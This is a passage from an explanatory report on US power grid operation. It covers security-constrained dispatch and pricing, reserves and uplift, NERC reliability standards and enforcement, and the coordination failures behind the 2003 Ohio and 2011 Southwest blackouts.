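Security therefore costs $3,000 an hour, because 100 MW of production moves to a plant that is $30 per MWh more expensive. Hajiesmaili and colleagues call the ratio of the two totals the price of security, here about 1.46. They show that this ratio depends heavily on where customers are. If 50 MW of the demand moved west, security would still cost $3,000, but the totals would fall to $5,000 and $8,000, raising the ratio to 1.6. If the east needed only 100 MW, security would cost nothing.

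Whether $3,000 an hour is worth paying depends on how often lines fail and how much damage a failure would do. Suppose that losing one line without N-1 would black out the whole east for four hours, and that each undelivered megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000. The damage would be $10 million, so the precaution would pay for itself if it prevented one such blackout about every 3,300 hours, or four and a half months. If the lines were more reliable than that, it would cost more than it saved. The N-1 rule applies in either case.

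The cost also depends on what the operator can do after a failure. If each line could carry 120 MW for a few hours, the operator could send 120 MW and reduce the cost of security to $2,400. It could go further and send the full 200 MW, relying on the eastern plant to replace half of it within minutes of a failure, but only if the surviving line can bear a double load until then. Hajiesmaili and colleagues call this the corrective approach and found that most operators used the more expensive preventive one, perhaps partly because fast correction needs better communication and control.

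### Prices in place of commands

The same calculation produces the prices. A locational marginal price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a particular place, given all the limits. In the example, another megawatt-hour in the west would come from the western plant, so the price there is $20. The east can't import any more, so its price is $50. In a real network, the price also includes the cost of the energy that lines lose as heat.

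At these prices neither owner gains by departing from its instructions. The western plant has 200 MW to spare, but each extra megawatt-hour would earn $20 and cost $20. For the eastern plant, both figures are $50. With a single price of $50 everywhere, the western owner would make $30 on every extra megawatt-hour and would want to run at full output, which would overload the lines after a failure. The operator would have to order the plant to produce less. An integrated utility didn't have this problem, because its plant managers earned nothing by exceeding the output the control room requested.

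For this to work, prices have to reflect the limits that would apply after a failure. Suppose eastern demand were 180 MW. Two working lines could carry all of it, so a price calculation that ignored failures would show no congestion and set the price at $20 everywhere. Under N-1 the eastern plant would still have to supply 80 MW, and at that price it would lose $2,400 an hour. *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that markets whose prices ignore failures often need large side payments to make generators follow instructions.

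In the original example, eastern customers pay $12,500 for their 250 MWh and the two plants receive $9,500. The remaining $3,000, a congestion surplus, equals the cost of security only because of the numbers chosen here. A non-profit system operator passes this money on, largely to holders of financial contracts called transmission rights, so it has no reason to want congestion.

The argument also depends on owners offering their power at cost. Prices can replace commands here only because the operator also regulates those offers. Under N-1, the east needs 150 MW from a plant with no local rival, whose owner could ask for $500 instead of $50. Without N-1, the east would need only 50 MW from that plant, so the rule strengthens the owner's position. PJM's software therefore tests for market power by checking whether the other sellers could still relieve a congested line if a given seller and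 the two largest others withdrew. If they couldn't, PJM can hold the seller to an offer based on its costs. Plants with capacity commitments must submit these cost-based offers in advance.

### From five minutes to a few seconds

PJM repeats the dispatch calculation every five minutes, each time for a moment eight to ten minutes ahead. The software produces several solutions based on different adjustments to the demand forecast, and a dispatcher approves one. Each plant then receives a new target.

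The calculation has to allow for plants that have not yet reached the output they were last told to produce. Suppose a plant is producing 200 MW, has been told to reach 230 MW and can change its output by 4 MW a minute. It can reach only 220 MW in the next five minutes, so the new calculation starts from 220. The operator would also see at this step if a plant had ignored its instructions, and would have to plan around it.

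Demand keeps changing between these instructions. The control room still calculates the area control error described in the first section, and every few seconds its computer sends correcting signals to plants, batteries and some large customers. These have sold the operator a service called regulation, which means they automatically raise or lower their output or consumption when signaled. PJM now buys regulation in half-hour periods.

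### Settlement

A plant's payment depends on both markets. Suppose the eastern plant sold 150 MWh for one hour in the day-ahead market at $50, for $7,500. A fault then limits it to 110 MWh, and the real-time price rises to $80. The owner has to buy the missing 40 MWh at $80, so it keeps $4,300. If the plant had produced 10 MWh more than it sold, the owner would have earned $800 on top of the $7,500.

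Each seller's profit on a small change in output therefore depends on the real-time price, however much it sold the day before. Most of the money still changes hands at the day-ahead price. Ferris (2026) notes in *Markets and Pricing* that New England's real-time market clears a much smaller volume than its day-ahead market.

The settlement rules also apply to an owner that doesn't want to run a scheduled plant. The owner has to call PJM, which checks whether reliability depends on the plant. If it doesn't, the plant can stay off and the owner pays the resulting charges. If it does, the market manual still lets the owner decline, but PJM records a forced outage in addition to the charges. Different rules apply to orders that the owner is legally required to obey.

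### Where prices aren't enough

Plants earn the energy price by producing, but an operator also needs some plants to hold capacity back. In the example, N-1 protects the east against losing a line but not against losing its own plant. If that plant failed while producing 150 MW, the east would need 250 MW from the west over lines that can carry 200. It would be 50 MW short however much spare capacity the west had, so it needs at least 50 MW of local reserve, perhaps from customers willing to switch off.

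Operators buy such reserves separately from energy. A plant that could produce a megawatt-hour for $20 when the price is $50 gives up $30 by not selling it, so it will hold back capacity only if the reserve price covers that loss. PJM's software chooses energy and reserves together to minimize their combined cost. Retailers and other companies that supply customers pay for the reserves in proportion to their customers' demand. When reserves run short, penalty prices raise the energy price, which can reach $3,700 per megawatt-hour before adjustments for congestion and losses. A plant that sells ten-minute reserve but doesn't respond fully in an event lasting at least ten minutes must repay money it earned earlier.

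*Generator Contingency Modeling in Electric Energy Markets* describes how the Midcontinent ISO changed its market software to model the loss of the largest generator in each zone, so that it could check whether reserves can reach the place that needs them.

Starting costs create another gap. Suppose a gas turbine costs $1,000 to start, offers energy at its running cost of $50 per MWh, and runs for one hour at 100 MW. If its offer sets the market price, it earns $5,000 but costs $6,000 to run. Owners would not willingly take that loss, so the operator covers the missing $1,000 with a make-whole payment, which is one type of what the industry calls uplift.

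PJM reduces the gap by calculating prices separately from dispatch. For plants that can start within an hour and have a minimum run time of an hour or less, the pricing calculation spreads the starting cost over the output. This adds $10 to the turbine's offer, so it can set a price of $60 and recover its costs. The drawback is that the owner of a small plant that offered at $55 and was left idle by the dispatch calculation would now want to run it.

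Uplift is a problem for the market because it doesn't appear in the price. An investor can't see from a $50 price that the system needed a $60 plant, and customers can't avoid the charge by using less power in the expensive hour. FERC's aims in an order on price formation included reducing uplift and making plants' incentives consistent with their dispatch signals. FERC later proposed charging real-time uplift to the participants whose transactions could reasonably be expected to have caused it, but left this out of its final rule, Order 844 of 2018. Electric Energy Online reports that the order requires operators to publish monthly figures on uplift by zone and by plant. They must also list the size and location of each commitment they make themselves, and the reason for it, so outsiders can see how often operators have overruled the market.

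Prices may also be too low to keep a plant open. The eastern plant in the example earns exactly its offered cost, which leaves nothing for permanent staff or major repairs unless prices are higher at other times or it has other income. If its owner closed it, the east could safely import only 100 of the 250 MW it needs. The operator can offer such a plant a reliability must-run contract, which covers its costs until a new line or another plant can replace it. PJM did this with Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore that its owner had planned to close in 2025. FERC approved payments to keep it available until 2029 while utilities build new lines. Competition can't set the price of such a contract, because there is only one seller.

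Some dispatch decisions are made outside the price calculation. For certain lines, PJM monitors overloads but doesn't let congestion on them set prices. To relieve an overload there, dispatchers may have to tell plants to change their output, even though the local price gives the owners no reason to do so. Dispatchers can also switch lines on or off, change the settings of devices that steer power between paths, and cut trades with neighboring regions.

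If none of that works, PJM can order load shedding. The companies carrying out the order disconnect customers regardless of what those customers would have paid to keep their power. PJM's pricing rules then treat reserves in the affected area as short until the emergency ends. Otherwise, a calculation based on the reduced demand could show ample supply and a low price.

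## Why do separate firms obey the coordinator?

An operator's prices make most of its dispatch instructions worth following, but some orders leave the recipient worse off. A wind farm told to cut its output loses revenue, and a distribution company told to disconnect customers loses sales and has to answer their complaints. Firms obey such orders partly because they have signed agreements to do so and because a 2005 federal law made reliability standards binding.

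### Who can give orders to whom

The roles of NERC, a system operator and a reliability coordinator are easy to confuse, partly because one organization may hold two of them. NERC writes and enforces reliability standards but, unlike a system operator, doesn't run any part of the grid. A reliability coordinator has the highest operating authority over a wide area and can direct the other operators in it.

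A reliability coordinator doesn't have to be independent, and a firm can be under an ISO's command without belonging to the ISO. PJM and the Midcontinent ISO are the reliability coordinators for their own regions, as Order 2000 requires of RTOs. In much of the Southeast, the coordinators are large utilities that own power plants, such as Southern Company and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. California's ISO is the coordinator for much of the West, including many utilities that have never joined it.

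NERC's older policies assigned almost every reliability task to the operator of a control area, who usually worked for an integrated utility. Restructuring then divided those tasks differently in different places, which made rules written for control areas hard to apply. In 1999 a NERC task force began listing every reliability task and grouping them into functions. The resulting functional model doesn't depend on how a region has organized its industry. Each company registers for the functions it performs, and each standard lists the functions it applies to. An ISO and an integrated utility that both balance supply and demand therefore follow the same balancing standards. Every line and plant has one reliability coordinator, one balancing authority and one transmission operator, so that orders don't conflict or leave gaps.

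The table shows the main lines of command in the model. The numbers are counts of US companies registered in July 2025 (FERC, 2026), and many companies hold several roles.

| Role | US companies | Can give orders to |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | 12 | All the roles below |
| Balancing authority | 97 | Generators, to change output; transmission operators and distribution companies, to reduce voltage or shed load |
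| Transmission operator | 166 | Distribution companies, to shed load; balancing authorities too, when restoring power after a blackout |
| Distribution company | 298 | None of the others |
| Generator owner | 1,314 | None of the others |

The model includes the market operator only as a point of contact between reliability and commerce. Under NERC's standards, an ISO's power to give orders comes from its registration as a coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator, so it would keep that power if its market closed. But in the model, the coordinator orders changes in dispatch ahead of time only where the market hasn't already removed the problem.

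Nobody ranks above a reliability coordinator, so neighboring coordinators have to work together as equals. Another standard requires them to agree on operating procedures and to avoid harming each other's areas.

NERC stopped maintaining the model in 2019. Its registration rules now determine which companies must comply, but the standards still use the model's categories.

### The duty to comply

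The central rule, NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination*, requires the coordinator to act to protect reliability in its area, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution companies must comply with those instructions. A company that can't carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator.

A company may refuse an instruction only if it is physically impossible to carry out or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Cost is not an excuse, and neither is a contract to sell the power elsewhere. An owner can refuse to run a turbine beyond what the machine can bear, or to exceed the limit in a pollution permit. (The Secretary of Energy can override some permit limits with an emergency order under a different section of the Federal Power Act.)

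The owner decides at the time whether an exception applies, because the coordinator can't inspect the turbine. The owner must later be able to produce the safety, equipment or legal requirement it relied on, and both sides must keep voice recordings for 90 days and documents for 12 months. Under this standard, any failure to comply without a valid exception is a "severe" violation.

The duty to report a problem matters because it lets the coordinator call on someone else instead of counting on help that isn't coming. White & Case, a law firm that summarizes NERC's enforcement cases, describes an example from Texas. At 5:49 a.m. on February 2, 2011, after cold weather had disabled power plants, the Texas operator ordered companies to cut the demand of customers who had agreed to this in advance. Enerwise Global Technologies was supposed to cut 32.5 MW within ten minutes, but it could not do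 so and failed to tell the operator.

An earlier version of the standard, which NERC's board adopted in 2012, used the term "reliability directive". FERC objected that directives should be mandatory at all times, "not just during emergencies", since an operator may need to switch a line on or off on an ordinary day. NERC changed the term to "operating instruction", and FERC approved the new version in November 2015. That version is still in force. FERC's notice of March 2026 lists it as current, and *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a summary by the Texas regional enforcement body, lists no successor among the standards due to take effect.

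### An emergency, step by step

Suppose a region imports 1,900 MW on a hot afternoon over a group of lines with a combined limit of 2,000 MW. Above that limit, the failure of one line could cause voltage to collapse across several companies' areas. Each company's operators may see only their own lines, so the reliability coordinator calculates the limit.

At 4:00 p.m. a plant producing 600 MW inside the region fails. Plants elsewhere make up the loss within seconds, and imports jump to 2,500 MW, which is over the limit. Breaching this kind of limit could make the grid unstable, break it into separate pieces or start a cascade of failures. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011) approved rules that require coordinators to act promptly in such cases. NERC's glossary allows at most 30 minutes to correct the breach, and some limits have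 shorter deadlines. The coordinator must prepare its response in advance and start it early if its analysis predicts a breach.

The coordinator tells the balancing authority to use reserves inside the region, which supply 300 MW by 4:10. It also cancels 100 MW of exports to a neighbor. Imports are now 2,100 MW, still 100 MW over the limit, and no other plant can start in time. At 4:15 the coordinator orders the local companies to shed 100 MW of load, and by 4:20 they have switched off enough neighborhoods to bring the flow down to the limit.

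When an operator orders companies to cut 100 MW of demand, it usually divides the cut in proportion to each company's demand. A company with 5 percent of the region's demand would have to cut 5 MW. If it alone refused, it would spare its own customers and add little to the risk of a blackout, but if every company refused, the whole region could lose power. An integrated utility that served the whole region didn't have this problem, because no other company could make the cuts for it.

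By 5:00 the line limit is safe, but the region has used up its reserves and demand is still rising. It now faces a shortage of supply. For this kind of emergency NERC defines three levels of alert, which the reliability coordinator declares:

- **Level 1.** All available plants are in use, and the balancing authority is worried about keeping enough reserve.
- **Level 2.** The balancing authority can no longer meet its expected needs and starts measures to reduce demand.
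- **Level 3.** Load shedding is imminent or has begun.

MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022) list the Midcontinent ISO's actions at the two higher levels. At level 2 it calls on customers who have agreed to use less electricity, uses its contingency reserves, buys emergency power, appeals to the public and prepares for load shedding. At level 3 it orders rolling outages, in which each area loses power for a time. A coordinator can go straight to level 3 if events move too fast, and it can shed load to protect a line without declaring any level.

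According to Coyne's summary, the rules for load shedding by operators in the current emergency standard, EOP-011-4, took effect in October 2024, but some of the rules for automatic load shedding will not apply until April 2027. In automatic load shedding, relays disconnect customers when frequency or voltage falls too low.

### Agreements, tariffs and lawsuits

An ISO's authority began with contracts. A utility that joins signs an agreement to operate its lines as the ISO directs, and a power plant must accept the ISO's rules to connect and sell power. Some of a coordinator's powers still depend on these agreements. In NERC's functional model, for example, the coordinator can order changes to maintenance plans only as agreements permit.

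An ISO's tariff is stronger than an ordinary contract with limited penalties, because the ISO files it with FERC and FERC can penalize a company for breaking it. FERC's list of civil penalties includes a 2023 settlement with two AES companies in California, whose plants had repeatedly failed to reach the output that the owners had registered with the ISO. The companies had regularly offered that full output in the energy markets and sold capacity that the plants could not reasonably provide. They returned $2.97 million and paid a penalty of $3.03 million, without admitting a violation.

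Operators also need protection from lawsuits over the harm their orders cause. If an operator blacks out a city to save the region, every business in the city could sue, and fear of being sued might make the operator wait too long. ISO tariffs therefore generally exclude claims for damages unless the operator committed gross negligence or intentional misconduct. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court went further and ruled that the Texas operator has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most private lawsuits, just as it shields a state agency.

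These protections leave people with little recourse when an operator makes an ordinary mistake. Regulators have to discipline the operator, but fines are a weak tool against a non-profit because its members and customers end up paying them. The standards still apply to coordinators. According to White & Case's notes, the Texas operator reported itself in 2016 for failing to monitor its area continuously for about 47 minutes.

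### The law behind the standards

NERC's rules were voluntary until the 2000s. In 2005, two years after a blackout across the Northeast and Ontario, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, one certified organization develops reliability standards, which become mandatory when FERC approves them. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

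NERC is thus a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor. Section 215 covers all users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, whether or not they have joined an ISO. That includes city-owned utilities and companies in Texas, most of which are outside FERC's ordinary authority over rates.

The law also limits what NERC can demand. Its standards can govern how companies operate their equipment and design planned additions, so NERC can penalize a company that ignores an order to shed load. But the standards can't require anyone to enlarge existing facilities or build new lines or plants, even if doing so would make such orders unnecessary.

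### How industry and government make a standard

A proposal for a standard goes to a drafting team of mostly industry experts. The team publishes a draft for comment, and registered companies and other interested groups vote on it. Approval requires two-thirds of the vote, weighted by type of participant so that the most numerous type can't outvote the rest. The draft then goes to NERC's board and finally to FERC. Critics of self-regulation object that companies vote on their own obligations.

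EOP-004-5, a recent revision of the standard on reporting grid disturbances, passed with 91.37 percent approval, with 245 votes cast, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's system operator. NERC (2026) put the revision on the agenda of its board's mid-year meeting, and FERC approved it on August 10.

FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it can't write one. It can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject or to change an existing one. In *Order No. 713-A* (2009), FERC approved a standard on canceling power transactions while directing NERC to modify it. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for data centers and other large computing loads by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal in November.

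This arrangement leaves the technical drafting to people who run the equipment, but a standard that FERC had ordered could stall if companies voted it down. NERC's rules therefore let its board step in. The board first used this power in August 2024, after companies failed to approve a standard on how solar farms, wind farms and batteries must respond to disturbances. A revised version then passed and took effect in October 2026.

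Even without a dispute, the process can be slow. FERC (2026) issued a final rule in March on a cybersecurity standard that NERC had submitted in December 2024. Coyne lists its enforcement date as July 2029, more than four and a half years after NERC submitted it. Some of that time lets companies replace equipment and retrain staff, but the risk remains until then.

NERC is trying to shorten the drafting stage. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NERC's board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026. The recommendations include choosing priorities twice a year, drawing on standing pools of experts, simplifying the ballots and creating a faster route for urgent standards. NERC scheduled a late-October vote on the necessary rule changes.

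### Audits and penalties

NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional bodies. FERC's *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008) describes how these bodies audit companies and require them to certify whether they comply with particular standards. Companies also report their own violations. The auditors' methods are public. ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for much of the area between Illinois and New Jersey, mentions a common audit manual, a checklist and worksheets for individual standards in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026).

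If a regional body's staff believe a company has broken a standard, they can send it a notice that describes the violation and proposes a penalty. The company can accept the penalty, negotiate a settlement or contest it. FERC (2009) explains that NERC must file any penalty with FERC before it takes effect. FERC can then review the penalty on its own initiative or at the company's request.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026), but actual penalties for disobeying an instruction can be far lower. In March 2008, the Texas operator told Austin Energy, the city-owned utility of the Texas capital, to hold a wind farm's output to 38 MW. Austin Energy failed to comply and paid $50,000 in a settlement, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*.

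That sum may still be enough to deter such conduct. Producing 20 MW too much for a whole day, at $50 per MWh, would earn $24,000, and the operator can see the excess on its meters. Public ownership of the utility doesn't change the calculation much, though the city's customers or taxpayers bear the cost.

False information is harder to detect than open disobedience, so it can undermine the operator's plans for much longer. FERC found that between January 2008 and March 2011, Berkshire Power and the firm managing its plant misled New England's ISO by hiding maintenance and the resulting outages. The ISO was counting on a plant that was sometimes unavailable. The companies jointly paid $2 million for market violations, and Berkshire returned about $1 million in earnings. The separate penalty for breaking reliability standards was only $30,000, so most of the deterrent came from market law.

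Penalties for weak planning and poor operation can be larger. In 2014, Arizona Public Service agreed to a $3.25 million penalty for failing to perform some operating studies, coordinate them with its neighbors and run its system so that a disturbance would not cause an emergency. It could spend $1.25 million of that on improving reliability. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* (2026) lists a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy, a utility group based in New Orleans. The regional body claimed that Entergy's staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power.

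### From rigid rules to risk-based review

In the first years of mandatory standards, NERC put even minor violations through the formal penalty process. A missing signature on a maintenance record could require much of the same paperwork as a serious operating error. Cases piled up, and by 2009 NERC was combining large numbers of them into a single "omnibus" filing to FERC.

In 2011 NERC introduced a simpler procedure for low-risk violations, called Find, Fix, Track and Report, and it later added a category called compliance exceptions. Under both, a company that corrects the violation normally pays no penalty, though the regional body keeps a record. Auditors, who used to check every company against the same long list of requirements, now assess how much damage a company's failures could do to the grid and concentrate on the standards that matter most for that company. A coordinator for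 several states gets more scrutiny than the owner of one small plant. RTO Insider reports that FERC and NERC have praised the handling of low-risk violations.

The change gives companies more reason to report their own mistakes, since admitting a small one no longer means a fine. It also frees auditors to examine whether a control room could handle a real emergency. But outsiders see fewer cases argued in detail, and the regional body has to judge correctly which violations are minor, often based on what the company reports.

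In October 2025 the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 for giving false information in an audit. Mondaq, a legal news service, described the case as a rare civil penalty for this offense. Such penalties may be rare because companies seldom mislead auditors or because auditors seldom catch them, and we can't tell which from enforcement records alone.

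## What did the large blackouts show about coordination?

Much of this rulebook grew out of a blackout on August 14, 2003, when NERC's standards were still voluntary. It began in northern Ohio and cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from control-room logs, telephone transcripts and computer models. Coordination also broke down in two later blackouts, in the American Southwest in 2011 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

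### Ohio, August 14, 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility group that owned power plants and lines, ran the control area around Cleveland and Akron. Its reliability coordinator was MISO, then called the Midwest ISO. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the control area to the south, and its coordinator was PJM. The lines joining the two utilities therefore crossed the boundary between the two coordinators.

MISO still regarded its state estimator and contingency analysis as under development. At about 12:15 p.m. the estimator produced power flows that didn't match the meter readings, because its model showed an Indiana line as in service when it was disconnected. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had good results from both programs by 1:07. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

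MISO's staff noticed at about 2:40 that the estimator wasn't running. They restarted it, but it failed again. At 2:02 a tree had knocked out another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, which was in PJM's territory and sent no live data to MISO's estimator. Shortly after 3:00 an engineer worked out that this outage was the likely cause, but MISO's operators checked an outage schedule and told him the line was in service. They didn't call PJM to ask until 3:29, and contingency analysis didn't work until 3:41. Losing Stuart-Atlanta had almost no electrical effect on the Cleveland area. It mattered only because the missing data disabled MISO's tools.

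By then FirstEnergy had also lost track of its own system. Shortly after 2:14 the alarm software in its control room stalled. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP, but FirstEnergy's own operators weren't checking it. The server running the alarms failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. Technicians restarted the first server by 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. The operators heard no alarms and assumed all was well. AEP called at 2:32 to say a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected, and called again at 3:19. Both times FirstEnergy's staff said they had seen no sign of it.

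The area had lost a 597-megawatt generating unit at 1:31, but it could still withstand one more failure. Three 345-kilovolt lines then failed within 36 minutes, each after touching a tree that had grown too tall.

| Line | Failed at | Load, as a share of its emergency rating | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 3:05 | 44% | MISO found out that evening; investigators found no sign that FirstEnergy knew before the blackout |
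| Hanna-Juniper | 3:32 | 88% | MISO saw an overload and called FirstEnergy at 3:36, unaware that this line had already failed |
| Star-South Canton | 3:41 | 93% | AEP saw it and told FirstEnergy at 3:45 |

After the first of these failures, the area no longer met the N-1 criterion, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to meet it again. MISO's data on the failure showed only that some circuit breakers had changed position, and its software didn't translate that into the loss of a line.

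At 3:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange the cancellation of 350 MW of power transactions to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so staff stopped to check why AEP needed so much, and the line failed six minutes after the request. The cancellation would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to FirstEnergy's own customers.

Power then moved onto smaller lines, and these began to fail too. At 3:56 PJM warned FirstEnergy that another large line, Sammis-Star, was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy couldn't confirm the overload. Its operators were using a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of the total load on a line), while PJM, MISO and AEP were using 1,076.

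The Sammis-Star line disconnected at 4:05:57. Protective relays on many other lines across the region reacted to heavy load and low voltage as if they were short circuits, and disconnected those lines too. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down. Most of New York lost power even though its ISO ran the whole state as a single control area, without the divided control found in Ohio. The cascade stopped partly because the high-voltage networks of PJM and AEP were strong enough to absorb the disturbance.

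### The order that nobody gave

According to the task force, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, but only about a fortieth of what the blackout cut off. The necessary cut grew with each line that failed, and before 3:41 p.m. 1,000 MW or less might have been enough.

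FirstEnergy had no equipment to shed load automatically when voltage fell, and its operators didn't order load shedding because they didn't understand the danger. MISO's authority to order it was uncertain. FirstEnergy hadn't signed MISO's agreement for transmission owners and wasn't under its tariff, so MISO lacked the authority that NERC's policy said a reliability coordinator should have. The task force still concluded that MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to make its system safe. MISO gave no such order, so nobody knows whether FirstEnergy would have obeyed.

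PJM recognized the overloads earlier, but FirstEnergy's system was MISO's responsibility. The two coordinators had no agreed procedure for when one saw a limit violated in the other's area. At 3:48 they compared their figures for the Sammis-Star line, found that they didn't match, and wondered whether the Star-South Canton line had come back into service.

FERC had known that this boundary might cause trouble. Before approving MISO, it asked NERC whether the arrangement between MISO and PJM would be reliable, and NERC provisionally said yes. NERC audited both coordinators in late 2002, and they were still working on some of the auditors' recommendations when the task force reported in 2004.

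### Which failures came from separation?

Much of what went wrong in Ohio happened inside one company, FirstEnergy, and most of it could have happened inside an integrated utility. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. Its alarm software had failed before. Its own technicians didn't tell its control room that two servers had failed. The operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the operators who ran the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs.

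Earlier blackouts had similar causes. In July 1996 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the resulting cascade affected 2 million people across the West. That August, trees disconnected several lines in the Northwest, and operators ran the grid in an unsafe condition for about an hour without knowing it. The cascade that followed affected 7.5 million people. Both blackouts happened before California's ISO began operating in 1998.

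Other failures in 2003 arose between organizations, including MISO's missing data on the Stuart-Atlanta line, its weak authority over FirstEnergy and its lack of a joint procedure with PJM. Restructuring only partly explains these failures, since integrated utilities had always had neighbors whose systems they couldn't fully see. But restructuring added new coordinators, and utilities' choices about which one to join left a complicated border, where control areas under MISO met control areas under PJM in 18 places. MISO also had to work through 37 control areas. The task force mentions observers who thought some of these existed because they gave their owners a commercial advantage.

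The separation of power plants from lines had little to do with the start of the blackout, but it affected the supply of reactive power, which the area badly needed. Alternating-current systems need ordinary power to do useful work and reactive power to build up the magnetic fields in motors and transformers. Reactive power also supports voltage, but it doesn't travel far on heavily loaded lines, so a city needs sources nearby. A plant that produces more of it may have to sell less ordinary power. An integrated utility could tell its own plant to accept that loss. The task force wanted FirstEnergy to confirm that independent generators in its area had contracts that required them to supply reactive power on request and compensated them for lost sales.

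### Was competition to blame?

The task force concluded that long-distance trade did not cause the blackout in Ohio, although the pattern of flows affected where the cascade went and how fast it spread. Some critics blamed the growth of wholesale trading. Investor-owned utilities bought 17.8 percent of their energy from other companies in 1989 and 37.3 percent in 2002. The task force used transaction records from the afternoon of the blackout and a model of the network to work out what was loading each line. Just before the first of the three lines failed, power that FirstEnergy was neither buying nor selling made up only 10 percent of the load on the lines around Cleveland and Akron. At 3:42, canceling every such transaction would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star by 59 MW, or 4 percent.

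Critics at public meetings in Cleveland, New York and Toronto replied that companies were now sending power farther and in larger amounts than the grid's designers had planned for. Some called restructuring a major cause of the blackout.

The flow analysis is good evidence against the claim that trading overloaded FirstEnergy's lines, two of which failed well below their limits. It is weaker evidence against the broader complaint about competition. Companies under pressure to cut costs could also harm reliability slowly, by spending less on tree clearing, training or new lines, and a model of one afternoon's flows wouldn't show that. The task force asked the two governments to commission an independent study of competition and reliability, and its suggested topics included the lack of investment in transmission and the effect of state limits on retail prices. *General Information*, an archived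 list of documents from the investigation, records a report on the subject and workshops in both countries in September 2005.

### Reforms after 2003

NERC found seven violations of its policies: four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO, and one by MISO and PJM together. None led to a fine, because NERC had no power to impose one. The task force observed that companies had not fully carried out many of the same remedies when investigators of earlier blackouts recommended them. Its most important recommendation was to make the standards binding, which Congress did in 2005 through section 215.

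NERC had no standard on trees in 2003, so it wrote one requiring companies to keep trees and other vegetation a minimum distance from important lines. Another new standard requires relay settings that let a line carry well above its normal load without disconnecting, which keeps more lines in service during an emergency. NERC also set training requirements for operators. MISO and PJM signed an agreement on sharing data and relieving overloads across their border.

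The task force also recommended that FERC not let a new ISO or RTO start work until its reliability tools were ready. MISO had taken responsibility for a region of more than a million square miles while it was still developing the software it needed to watch that region.

### The Southwest, September 8, 2011

Binding standards didn't prevent another blackout in which operators failed to see trouble coming from outside their systems. At 3:27 p.m. on September 8, 2011, a technician at an Arizona Public Service substation made a mistake while switching equipment, and a 500-kilovolt line that carried power toward San Diego disconnected. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers had lost power in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). A customer is a metered account, often a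 whole household, and KESQ's *Feds cite poor planning for 2011 blackout* (2012) puts the number of people affected at 7 million. All of San Diego lost power. Sewage pumping stations also lost power, and officials closed beaches because of spills, according to NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event*.

Under the N-1 criterion, the grid should have survived the loss of one line. Instead, the line's power moved onto smaller lines, including those of the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in California's southeastern desert. Within a minute, the extra load had disconnected two of the district's transformers. The district's contingency analysis had already shown that losing one would overload the other, but the operator on duty wasn't watching those results.

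More lines and generators disconnected as voltage fell. San Diego came to depend on a group of lines from the north, which soon became overloaded. An automatic scheme known as the "Safety Net" then cut the connection to protect the rest of the grid (Mirheydar, 2012, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout*). This left San Diego and its neighbors isolated with too little generation, and their system collapsed.

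Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists the main weaknesses that the investigators found:

- Operators planned each day with outdated models of their neighbors' networks.
- During the day they couldn't see enough of what was happening in those networks.
- They often ignored equipment below 100 kilovolts, although it could affect the larger grid.
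- They hadn't identified some of the limits whose breach could start a cascade.
- They hadn't studied how automatic protection schemes, such as the one that cut off San Diego, would interact with the rest of the system.

Arizona Public Service and the Imperial Irrigation District were integrated utilities, but owning plants and lines together gave little protection because the crucial information was about other utilities' grids. San Diego's utility had placed its lines under California's ISO, but the blackout reached it through networks that the ISO didn't run. Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman at the time, said the report showed a growing need to coordinate grid operations in the West, KESQ reported.

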